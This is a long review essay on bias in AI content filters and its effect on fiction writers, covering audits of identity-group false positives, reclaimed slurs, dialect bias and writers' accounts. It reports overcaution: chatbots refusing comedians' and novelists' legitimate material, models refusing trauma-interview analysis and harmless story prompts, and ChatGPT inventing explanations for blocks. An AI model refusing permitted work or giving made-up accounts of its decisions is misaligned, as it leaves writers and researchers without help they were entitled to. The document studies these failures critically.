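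For sexual orientation, the comments support Keisha D. LGBT content had higher ratios than straight content on every service, and the regression showed no sign that OpenAI's filter or Llama Guard wrongly flagged straight content more than usual. On stories, only Claude's flags and Google Cloud's scores show a clear gap in the same direction. Straight stories did slightly worse than LGBT stories on OpenAI's flags, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

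Comments about white people had higher ratios than comments about non-white people on every service, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. The examples that Proebsting and colleagues print suggest a reason. They read 50 wrongly flagged comments from each service, and most of those from OpenAI, Claude and Llama Guard were about politics, religion or prejudice, often in an argumentative tone. One comment counted as wrongly flagged by Llama Guard claims that "Cultural Marxist" schemers are using immigration to eliminate Europeans. Human labelers marked it acceptable, but many readers would flag it too. If many comments about white people or Muslims are of this type, the ratios for those groups partly measure mistakes in the labels.

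### What the groups contain

The stories mostly avoid that problem because few people would call a PG-13 plot summary hateful. They have a different weakness, which is clearest in the surprising figure for men.

OpenAI's filter made far more mistakes on some datasets than on others. The audit's counts imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of acceptable texts in OpenAI's test set and 7% of acceptable film plots, but only about 0.3% of the shortest television synopses. More than nine in ten texts about men came from the test set and the film plots, while most texts about LGBT people were television synopses. Pooling the datasets therefore raises the ratio for men and lowers it for LGBT people, regardless of how the filter treats texts about either group. Among film plots alone, no group had a ratio above 1.64 for OpenAI's filter.

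The groups also differ in genre. Proebsting and colleagues identified films about men partly from Wikipedia's categories for films about kings, princes, brothers, and fathers and their children, and films about kings tend to involve war. The "straight" films were American romantic comedies that didn't appear on any LGBT list, and romantic comedies are usually gentle. The non-Christian category covers Islam, Judaism and Buddhism, but also Satanism and Voodoo, so it probably contains many horror films.

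Even so, the finding about non-Christian religions is better supported than the one about men. Among film plots alone, the non-Christian group had the worst ratio on all three services that returned flags and on all three sets of scores. The numbers are small, though. Of the group's 68 acceptable plots, OpenAI's filter flagged eight, Claude ten and Llama Guard one.

Proebsting and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the gaps in film and television to identity alone, but they argue that differences in subject matter are part of what they set out to measure. That seems fair, because if many stories about Muslims are set in wars, a filter that is strict about violence will block more stories about Muslims, even if religion has no effect on its decisions. A Muslim novelist writing about the siege her family survived loses the chapter whether the filter reacts to religion or to violence.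 The remedy would depend on the cause, though, since a filter that reacts to the word "mosque" needs retraining, while one that reacts to the shelling needs a more lenient rule on violence.

The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring stories for each service. Violence was the most common theme for every service, although most of Llama Guard's mistakes fitted no theme. Llama Guard flagged a synopsis in which a zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park.

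The filters still wrongly flagged stories much less often than comments. OpenAI's filter flagged about 3% of acceptable stories and 20% of acceptable comments, and Llama Guard flagged 6% and 20%. The paper gives 8% and 60% for Claude, but the 60% can't be right, because with the reported ratio of 1.97 for white people, it would mean flagging 118% of the comments about them. Counts elsewhere in the paper point to about 30%. The gap between stories and comments may be due to tone, since a synopsis is calmer and tidier than an angry comment. But in the regression, longer texts got more wrong flags on every service except Llama Guard, which is a bad sign for anyone writing whole chapters.

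### Flagging by association

Services that report categories give some idea of why they flag a text. OpenAI, Google Cloud and Llama Guard were more likely to link disability than other subjects with self-harm. They linked both LGBT and straight content with sex, and non-Christian content with hate. A plausible cause is that a classifier learns which words tend to appear together. If many of its training examples about depression also mention suicide, a cheerful scene in a psychiatric ward may get a higher self-harm score than the same scene in an office. A comedian quoted in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) had a similar problem when a chatbot treated dark material as a sign of suicidal intent.

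However, some of Google Cloud's categories cover ordinary topics, such as health, finance, politics, and religion and belief, so a high score doesn't always mean a text was flagged as harmful. The audit used each text's highest score in any category, so a film about a rabbi could get a high score simply for being about religion. This probably explains much of Google's ratio of 3.58 for non-Christian stories, its highest for any group. A writing tool that ignored the religion category might block none of those stories.

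One dataset uses short template phrases instead of stories, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". Only the identity term changes, so any difference between groups must come from the term itself. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar templates, and the training mostly worked. The ratio for OpenAI's flags was 0.0 for men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians and disabled people, and 0.1 for non-Christian religions. But it was 1.83 for straight terms and 3.59 for LGBT terms. Words for any sexual orientation apparently kept some of their association with sex.

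The remaining gap is tiny in absolute terms. The ratio of 3.59 comes from 79 wrong flags among roughly 7,400 acceptable phrases, or about 1%. Other services did worse on the same phrases. Claude wrongly flagged about a third of the acceptable phrases containing terms for white people, for which its ratio was 5.15.

The filter that almost never flagged a phrase for naming a non-Christian religion had a ratio of 4.35 for stories about those religions. Training on isolated terms evidently did not make it treat plots equally. The horror films and the pooling must account for some of the difference, but a developer who tested only with templates would have concluded that the religious gap was gone.

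Perspective came closest to equal treatment. Most of its ratios were near 1, and the worst in either pool was 1.58, for LGBT content in comments. Jigsaw has published research on this bias since 2018, and Proebsting and colleagues take Perspective's results as evidence that other companies could reduce their own bias. But Perspective still had a ratio of 3.6 for LGBT terms in the templates.

### Scripts and synopses

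The idea of testing filters on television came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. When they tried using ChatGPT as a scriptwriter, it often refused. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes one case in which they gave it a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode and got a red policy warning instead of a script.

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from 100 popular American shows. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from the synopses, then ran those scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's filter. The filter flagged 69% of the real scripts, including half of those rated TV-PG, a rating that warns only that a show may not suit younger children. It flagged about 19% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17% of GPT-4's. Violence was by far the most common reason, and superhero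 shows such as *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* were among the worst affected.

This affects how to read the later audit, because a filter may treat a synopsis differently from a draft. It might allow "A customer racially abuses a shopkeeper" but stop the dialogue. OpenAI's filter flagged 69% of real scripts in one study and about 3% of acceptable synopses and similar texts in the next, so synopses probably understate how often writers' drafts are flagged. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The real scripts included shows for adults, and a full-length script, at nearly 12,000 words, has about twenty times as much text to set off a filter as the scripts the models wrote. OpenAI also replaced the filter between the two studies, within weeks of the first, and the researchers could no longer run the old version.

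Mahomed and colleagues call their results on identity "not definitive" because too few episodes carried each tag. They noticed that Jewish content scored higher for harassment than Muslim or Christian content, and that female nudity scored higher for sexual content than male nudity, but they couldn't tell whether these differences came from bias in the filter or in television itself.

### Newer filters

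Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes over time in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, translated them into Chinese, and repeatedly asked models to reproduce the text with the prompt "repeat after me". In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China. OpenAI's newer moderation filter flagged 2.4% of pages, about four in five of them for violence.

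Dai and colleagues tested Wikipedia pages rather than fiction and didn't calculate ratios by identity group, but one of their results resembles the audit's. When they combined OpenAI's filter with its models to imitate ChatGPT, religious traditions were among the three most refused categories, and the leading topics in that category were Islam, Muslim Americans and Judaism. Each topic has about ten pages, so this is only a hint that the religious gap persisted beyond the 2024 filters. GPT-5 also refused to repeat the page on ethnic stereotypes because it "contains derogatory stereotypes", the same mistake that blocks the novelist's scene.

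Refusals also changed without announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion that it had previously repeated. Dai and colleagues couldn't establish why. A novelist writing about an abortion clinic could have found the tool stricter from one week to the next, and a one-off audit of bias could go out of date just as fast.

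*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the missed harm that the 2024 audit left out. It adapted the television study's method to 258 counselling transcripts, using newer filters from OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI's filter caught only 9% of what human annotators had marked as harmful, Meta's caught 34% and Google's caught 3%. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on harmful and harmless text, was between 0.51 and 0.53, while guessing would score 0.50. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged far more than the others, but about 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", which a counsellor can hardly avoid giving. This looks like flagging by association again, with the subject of a conversation triggering the filter whether or not anyone is at risk. The study didn't compare identity groups, and counselling sessions are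 a hard test for filters built to catch hate and violence. Still, the results make it hard to assume that filters block harmless text only because they catch most of the harm.

### What would settle the question

A better test would change only the people in a story. Researchers could commission full scenes, such as a family quarrel that ends in a punch, and write each one with a Muslim family, a Christian family and a family of no stated religion. Readers from those groups would judge which versions were acceptable, since a detail that is harmless in one may be a stereotype in another. The researchers would then run every version through current writing tools several times and record softened scenes as well as blocked ones. They would also need to test truly abusive texts about the same groups, because a tool could achieve equal false-positive rates by letting abuse through.

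The test would have to be fairly large. If a tool wrongly blocked 3% of scenes about one group and 6% about another, researchers comparing separate sets of scenes would need roughly 750 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using matched versions of the same scenes could reduce that number. AI companies could do much of this testing with drafts that users agreed to share, and only they can see how often writers give up after a block.

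If the tools blocked the Muslim family's quarrel more often than the Christian family's, supporters of firm blocking would have to accept that a stricter threshold on the same classifier would probably block more scenes with Muslim characters. If the tools treated both families alike, the gap in the film plots would more likely be due to war and horror, and the debate would then be about how much violence a writing tool should allow in any story.

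## Reclaimed slurs and dialect

A gay man opens his front door to two old friends and shouts, "Oh God, the f-words are here", using the actual slur. His friends laugh. If a stranger shouted the same sentence at them from a passing car, the friends would have good reason to be frightened. Linguists call the first use reclamation. Chance and colleagues, following the philosopher Robin Jeshion, distinguish two kinds. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has for many people. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie within the group but remains unacceptable as a name for the group, as with the n-word.

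Insular reclamation is especially hard for filters because the word keeps its power to hurt. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues point out in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) that many trans and non-binary communities also use mock rudeness to build solidarity, so a friendly sentence can look hostile.

They also measured how much judgments of harm depend on who is speaking. They took 109 tweets by non-binary people that a toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic, and made new versions by swapping in eight LGBTQ+ slurs. Gender-queer annotators judged each version twice. The annotators labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they supposed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% when they supposed that the author was an outsider.

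### What the text alone can't settle

Suppose a filter receives 100 identical passages containing a slur, 59 from members of the targeted group and 41 from people attacking it. If the filter has only the text, it can't tell them apart. Blocking them all wrongly blocks 59, and allowing them all lets 41 attacks through. Blocking some at random gives an accuracy between those two results on average. The filter therefore can't be expected to do better than the 59% accuracy of allowing everything, even with a larger model or more training data.

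Blocking everything makes sense only if letting an attack through is more than about 1.4 times (59 divided by 41) as bad as silencing a member of the group. Many supporters of firm blocking would say it is.

A filter can distinguish identically worded passages only by using information from outside the text, such as who wrote them, whom they were addressing or what came before. Suppose the filter uses writers' profiles to sort 100 such passages into two sets. The first has 60 passages, 54 of them by group members, and the second has 40, 5 of them by group members. Allowing the first set and blocking the second produces 11 errors, compared with 41 if the filter allows everything. Imperfect profiles can still help, as long as they are related to what the writers meant.

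Real passages are rarely identical, and some contain their own clues. In one of the tweets that Dorn and colleagues used, the writer says of the targeted group that "some of us are actually really dumb", and the word "us" shows that the writer belongs to it. Spelling can help too. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in social media posts. In the Italian test posts, *frocio*, a slur for gay men, appeared with two letters swapped dozens of times, and every one of those uses was reclaimed.

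Fiction usually gives more clues than a tweet about how a slur is meant. Readers of a novel know who is speaking, to whom, and how the characters get on, so a page or two of context would be enough to interpret the scene at the front door. The author's identity is less useful, because a straight novelist can write that scene well and a bigot can express his prejudice through a gay character's insults.

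### How filters handle reclaimed slurs

The numbers 59 and 41 come from a real set of 300 social media posts that Chance and colleagues collected, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five annotators from the relevant community labelled each post, and the majority judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on these posts in *Policy Over Purpose*.

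Four of the systems were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and AllenAI's WildGuard. Another four were related general models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, and WildChat. The ninth, Perspective, served as a baseline because Jigsaw is retiring it and platforms are replacing it with language models.

Chance and Chang compared each system's labels with the annotators' majority label using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. A system that labels half the posts as reclaimed would agree with the annotators about 50% of the time by chance. If it actually agreed 65% of the time, its kappa would be 0.30, because it gained 15 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement.

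Across all three slurs, the kappas ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt. Omni-Moderation's figure is a little puzzling because OpenAI's filter returns scores, but the paper also reports labels and written reasons from it. A general model running alongside the filter may have produced those. Systems built for moderation were no better overall than general models.

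WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, which is equivalent to making the 59 errors in the example above. AllenAI designed it to catch harmful requests to chatbots, and a tweet on its own isn't a request. However, a novelist who pastes a line of dialogue into a chatbot for editing is sending something very similar to such a tweet.

Llama Guard 3 put almost everything it flagged under "hate", whether or not the use was reclaimed. Its published policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, so applying it faithfully would leave most reclaimed uses unflagged. Omni-Moderation gave high hate and harassment scores to many reclaimed posts, but hate scores near zero to many derogatory posts with the b-word.

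One possible remedy is to explain reclamation to the system. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. For ShieldGemma, a guard model that reads a written policy, they also added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. ShieldGemma's F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. F1 combines the share of "reclaimed" labels that are correct with the share of reclaimed posts that the system finds.

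The gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds. ShieldGemma's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74 on this set, so a higher F1 doesn't show that a filter has learned to tell the two uses apart.

The definitions also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. When models gave reasons, they repeated words from the definitions whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling an n-word post derogatory.

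The general models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those behind the best writing tools of late 2026, which may well use definitions more intelligently. The posts are also short and have no story around them, which makes them a fair test of a filter that checks one line at a time but a poor test of a tool that has the whole chapter. Still, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services using more than five million queries, found that these services, like the small research models, wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs. They also wrongly flagged replies that argue against hatred.

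### Disagreement inside the group

The systems did worst on the n-word, where nearly all their kappa scores were negative and the best was 0.04. They did best on the b-word, which has spread far beyond the women who reclaimed it. Chance and Chang conclude that current systems work best for language that dominant groups have adopted and worst for language reclaimed within Black communities. The models' written reasons mentioned LGBTQ people unprompted when discussing the f-word, but rarely mentioned the Black community when discussing the n-word until the prompt stressed group membership.

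That may be right, but the labels may also be unreliable. In the original IYKYK study, Chance and colleagues measured agreement among the 21 annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but handles several annotators. Researchers usually want a value of about 0.80. On whether a slur was reclaimed, the b-word annotators reached 0.21, the f-word annotators 0.10 and the n-word annotators -0.03.

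The systems' results follow the same order. If annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, the majority label is close to arbitrary, and even an excellent system would struggle to match it. A kappa near zero on the n-word is therefore weak evidence against any of the systems.

The same study has better evidence, which doesn't depend on a majority label. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 for an author in the group and 0.14 for an outsider. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. Perspective's scores aren't really estimates of how many people would report a post, so the exact gaps mean little, but the difference between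 them is large. Perspective scored Black people's use of the word much as annotators judged its use by outsiders.

Some of the disagreement among annotators came from missing context. One post joked about people wanting "a lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found meaningless. They might have agreed if the text had been longer. Other differences had more to do with the readers' own lives. A trans participant said in an interview that they didn't reclaim the f-word because it seemed to belong to cisgender gay men. The study counts this person as a member of the community, but by their own account they are an outsider, and more context in the post would not change that.

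The 21 annotators were recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so they don't represent their communities. Their disagreement still shows that a developer can't learn a community's view by hiring a few gay or Black annotators.

Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed far more often, on 83% of posts when they assumed the author belonged to the group and 69.5% when they assumed the author was an outsider. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since only two people judged each post and the researchers later dropped 88 posts on which the two had taken opposite sides. But these annotators also worked from a written definition of harm, while Chance and colleagues gave theirs no training. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from annotators reading the question differently, which a clear rule could reduce.

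In the MultiPRIDE competition, the best systems scored higher in languages where annotators agreed more. Annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English, and the best systems' F1 scores, averaged over reclaimed and other posts, were 0.90, 0.78 and 0.64 respectively. These averages can hide poor performance on reclaimed posts. In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) report an English average of 0.62, but their system scored 0.93 on other posts and 0.31 on reclaimed ones, of which it found about a third.

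### Whether it helps to know the author

Dorn and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral identified harmful posts when told whether each post's author belonged to the targeted group. This information alone improved F1 scores little, but adding four worked examples with explanations helped more. On 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, no model's F1 score exceeded 0.24 under any conditions.

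F1 is a harsh measure when very few posts are harmful, and the published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 were. False-positive rates estimated from the same figures look more encouraging. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts when it had only the text, and about 35% once the prompt stated who the author was. That statement did not help LLaMA 2, but the worked examples cut its rate from about 45% to 15%. With each reduction, the model caught two fewer of the 15 harmful posts. These models are long obsolete, and a 15% error rate would still frustrate a novelist, but knowing who the author was did resolve some of the ambiguity.

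Author profiles were less useful in the MultiPRIDE competition. For Italian and Spanish, teams could add each author's short biography to the post. Of the systems entered both with and without biographies, more than half did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Ferrando and colleagues had expected a clear improvement. One team blamed biographies such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", which don't show how someone uses a slur.

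Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, went further and had a language model guess from each post and biography whether the author showed signs of belonging to or supporting the LGBTQ+ community. A classifier trained partly on these guesses did no better than one trained without them. The model marked about 40% of the Italian posts as coming from such authors, but only 19% contained reclaimed slurs, so knowing a person's community isn't enough to tell what they meant. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks of privacy violations and stereotyping. Chance and colleagues reject such profiling altogether because it supports surveillance.

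A writer can tell the tool who she is, but doing so can make it less likely to help. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia, sometimes after a short introduction of the user. When the introduction described a Black man instead of a white one, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to do the task. About 98% of such failures across the experiment were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals. The other model, Alibaba's Qwen 3, never refused. Completing a Wikipedia sentence is very different from writing a novel, and one model's behaviour may not generalise. Still, a Black novelist can't assume that stating her identity will make a tool more willing to write her grandfather's dialogue.

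### Dialect

Dialect doesn't create the same tie. "He ain't going nowhere" and "He isn't going anywhere" mean the same thing, and neither attacks anyone. A filter that scores the first as more toxic is simply making the kind of mistake that developers hope to remove with better training.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues of classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once the researchers told them its likely dialect. The classifiers had therefore learned part of their bias from the labels of people who misjudged the tweets. A later study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher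 on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

Those classifiers are now outdated, but newer language models show the same bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both African American English and standard American English, keeping the meaning the same, and asked 19 language models, including GPT-5, whether each was toxic or angry. Eighteen of the models called the African American English versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points, and all 19 called them angry more often, by an average of 15 points.

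Twenty messages are a small sample, and Törnberg built the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not match how anyone actually writes. The models were also answering a survey question, not blocking text, but a company that uses a general model as a cheap filter would be asking it much the same thing. *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching tool built around one toxicity classifier, shows a similar bias. At almost every threshold, the classifier flags harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in standard English.

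In Haq and Saldías's experiment, however, phrasing the instruction in African American English made little difference. Gemma 3 evaded the task 116 times with that instruction and 95 times with one in standard English, out of about 2,200 sentences each. The researchers used a single phrasing ("Yo, I'ma need some help"), and only the instruction was in dialect. These results are compatible if models react to dialect mainly in text they have to judge. The novelist could then ask for help in any dialect of English and run into trouble only when the filter checked her pages.

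A small bias can add up over a book. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of passages in standard English and 2% of those in African American English, and its errors were independent, a chapter of 50 passages would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful flag in standard English and a 64% chance in African American English. These rates are hypothetical because nobody seems to have published real ones for fiction. Dialect may also be lost in training, which this calculation leaves out. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that the models that score replies during preference training often favour standard English.

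### Testing with drafts

A decisive test would use unpublished fiction. Researchers could ask Black, LGBTQ+ and women writers for scenes in which characters use these slurs with affection, then commission a hostile counterpart to each scene containing the same line of dialogue. They would give current writing tools the line alone, then the page, then the whole chapter, and finally the chapter with a note from the writer about the writer and the book. Writers fluent in both African American English and standard English would write some of the scenes in both, which would avoid the stiffness of dialect produced by applying fixed rules.

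Readers from each community would judge every scene using a written definition of hate, and the researchers would keep every vote instead of only the majority's. They would then compare a tool's agreement with these readers to the readers' agreement with one another, so that nobody blamed the tool for failing to settle questions on which people also disagree. The researchers would also have to read what the tools wrote, because a tool can ruin a joke without blocking anything, for example by changing the host's greeting to "Oh God, you two are here."

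With about 200 affectionate scenes at each level of context, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful blocks from 20% to 10%, even if each level used different scenes. The hostile scenes matter just as much, because a tool could block fewer affectionate scenes simply by becoming more lenient and letting more of both kinds through, as ShieldGemma largely did. A tool that used the added context to tell the scenes apart would block fewer affectionate ones as it received more of the chapter, while still catching the hostile ones. Readers would probably still disagree about some scenes after reading the whole chapter, and the developer or the writer would have to decide whose reading of those scenes counts.

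## What writers report

Audits count a filter's mistakes, but only people who write with the tools can say how those mistakes affect them. *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers and the best-known attempt to ask, describes workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online later that year. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes trying to write usable material with a chatbot, filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard, all long obsolete.

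### Refused voices and subjects

One comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women. The chatbot answered that it was "committed to fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another comedian then asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because jokes about a group are riskier than jokes told by one of its members, and chatbots can answer the same request differently on a second try. A better test would have requested each monologue several times, always in the first person. But the first comedian wanted material from her own point of view, so the distinction didn't help her.

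Other comedians had trouble with particular words and subjects. One said the chatbot was "taking out the gay language" from material for a show about who decides what is politically correct. Another couldn't use "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to say the same thing. This comedian expected people of colour to have this problem more often, because they have more reason to write about those subjects. Seven of the 20 complained that the chatbots wouldn't help with sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes.

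One objection was that a chatbot can reject a joke too early, before the comedian has found out whether it could be saved. Comedians often start with a joke that is crude or unfair and work on it until an audience will accept it.

The comedians gave the chatbots an average of 54.6 out of 100 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent. Filtering was only part of the reason. The paper likens the chatbots' jokes to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist", and several comedians doubted that any model without a life of its own could be funny.

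The researchers also expected complaints about censorship and asked about moderation directly, so we can't tell from the discussions how many comedians would have raised the subject unprompted. The individual refusals are better evidence, since the comedians chose what to request.

For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States five weeks of access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in early 2024. They logged the artists' prompts and discussed them with the artists every week. One man asked for homoerotic poems and thought GPT-4 wrote like "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked for something more explicit, it refused. GPT-4 would probably have refused an equally explicit poem about a man and a woman, so the refusal alone doesn't show that it treated gay writing differently.

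Another participant tried to get a queer poem from GPT-4 and received lines about "hidden love", as if the lovers ought to be ashamed. She told it to take out the shame, and then had to tell it to take out the moral judgment too. The poem expressed an attitude she didn't share, even though no filter had blocked anything. Two participants who used GPT-4 to help with letters also felt that it made them more positive.

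DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts (19%), but over 70% of those attempts used a prompt that participants sent more than once. Taylor and colleagues didn't attempt the same analysis for GPT-4, whose refusals are harder to detect. One person sent nearly half of the 778 messages to GPT-4, and most of the group seemed more interested in finding the models' limits than in finishing any work with them. We therefore can't tell from their complaints how common these problems are for queer poets, only that they can occur.

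In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44% of the requests on average. The usual reason given was that the survivors' descriptions were too graphic, although the prompts explained that the work was research. The models also often refused passages about race and sex, which were central to the original study. The n-word "almost guaranteed refusal", even though the survivors weren't using it as an insult.

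The models only had to analyse these interviews, so 44% isn't a refusal rate for writing memoir. But survivors make almost the same request when they paste in a chapter and ask for its main themes. A model could also refuse a Black novelist who wants her grandfather's dialogue checked for consistency.

### What a block costs

Few writers whose scenes are blocked by a filter will speak to a researcher, but some complain online. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses Reddit posts about moderation and creative work, collected in October 2024. The random sample contains 130 posts and their 3,839 comments, and covers six tools. It includes images as well as writing. At least 58 of the posts came from forums for image generators, and some of the ChatGPT posts are also about images.

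Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the creative purpose of a request. They described blocks on horror, fantasy, romance, historical material and autobiography. One person was writing about a bank robber with Claude, which reportedly refused when the robber turned out to enjoy kicking puppies. A ChatGPT user lost a set of generated articles after mentioning an adult work on sexuality and gender studies in the prompt. These are the users' own accounts, and the one about the puppies seems to exaggerate what Claude wrote.

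Writers had trouble learning what triggered a block. Users of five tools reported vague or baffling explanations, often a stock notice that didn't identify the offending words. Some asked the chatbot for its reasons, but as one of them pointed out, ChatGPT has no information about why a filter stopped a request and will "just make up something based on the prompt". The alternative is trial and error. One user complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the words responsible, which left few messages for the actual work.

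Rewording a blocked prompt can also look like misconduct. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 text and image tools, and all 14 forbid users from getting around the tool's restrictions. Three mention warnings for people whose prompts break the rules. A novelist whose scene was wrongly blocked could reasonably worry that repeated attempts to reword the prompt will count as evasion.

She would probably have nobody to appeal to. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals covered restricted accounts, not blocked text. One person banned by OpenAI over DALL-E images waited five months to get the account back.

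The clearest description of self-censorship also comes from a DALL-E user, who had received many warnings "for nothing". This person kept dropping ideas for fear of another warning and eventually stopped using the tool. Lan Gao, the study's lead author, said in a University of Chicago article that such problems could "shift user's personal expressions from their original purpose". Warnings could plausibly have the same effect on a novelist, especially one who keeps her drafts in the account she might lose. But the study includes no similar report from a fiction writer, and people who drop a subject are unlikely to post about it.

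Some writers move to another tool. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censorship makes writing an adult novel with ChatGPT impossible*, a novelist reported that the chat containing their book had vanished after a long run of content warnings. Months of work survived because the writer had already copied the text into Sudowrite, a program for fiction writers. Another user replied that they had also lost work that day and that there had been an outage, so the outage is at least as likely a cause as the filter.

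Newer models still block harmless stories, sometimes for reasons unrelated to sex, hate or violence. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests how well AI tools help people design interactive stories. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four of the benchmark's harmless prompts as "violative cyber content". In other cases, a second attempt worked, or the testers had to add that the content was fictional. Four prompts are too few to show how often this happens, but a writer given that label would have to guess which part of her plot had caused the refusal.

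Many complaints about censorship aren't about filters. One ChatGPT user found that the hero of a fight scene could never suffer a setback without instantly recovering and becoming "a role model to everyone". Gao and colleagues attribute such upbeat writing mainly to the training that steers models towards widely accepted opinions. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a story-writing app, cites earlier research in which professional writers criticised AI prose for its clichés and "overly moralistic and predictable endings". As with the strangely polite abuser described earlier, a writer can't tell from the page whether training or bad writing is to blame.

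### Corrections and imitations

Some writers complain mainly that the tool corrects them. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2024), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used writing tools and then watched them write. Each participant spent three minutes typing a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, then looked at the corrections Google Docs suggested. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to continue the story for ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

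The participants had long used software that treated their language as a mistake. Autocorrect changed their slang, and spellcheckers underlined their names. One woman said she hated the red line and that it made her self-conscious about words she knew were right. Much of this concerns spelling software that predates chatbots, but a writer gets the same message when a language model tidies up her dialogue.

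Participants disagreed about ChatGPT's imitations. One gave it an "A for effort". Another found its attempt "almost disrespectful" and compared the slang to old films from the 1970s. A third had once asked ChatGPT for a conversation between himself and someone else. The dialogue opened with "Hey, dude" and still lacked what he called an "ethnic feel" after he had corrected it a few times. Some participants wanted the tools to learn African American English properly, while others thought the dialect should stay within Black communities. The researchers had told ChatGPT to match the writer's vernacular in the writing exercise, so a tool that imitates only on request wouldn't avoid the problem.

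Bad imitation may be worse for a novelist than refusal. If ChatGPT refuses to write her grandfather's lines, she writes them herself, but if it writes them badly, she has to notice the problem first, and a novelist from another background might miss it.

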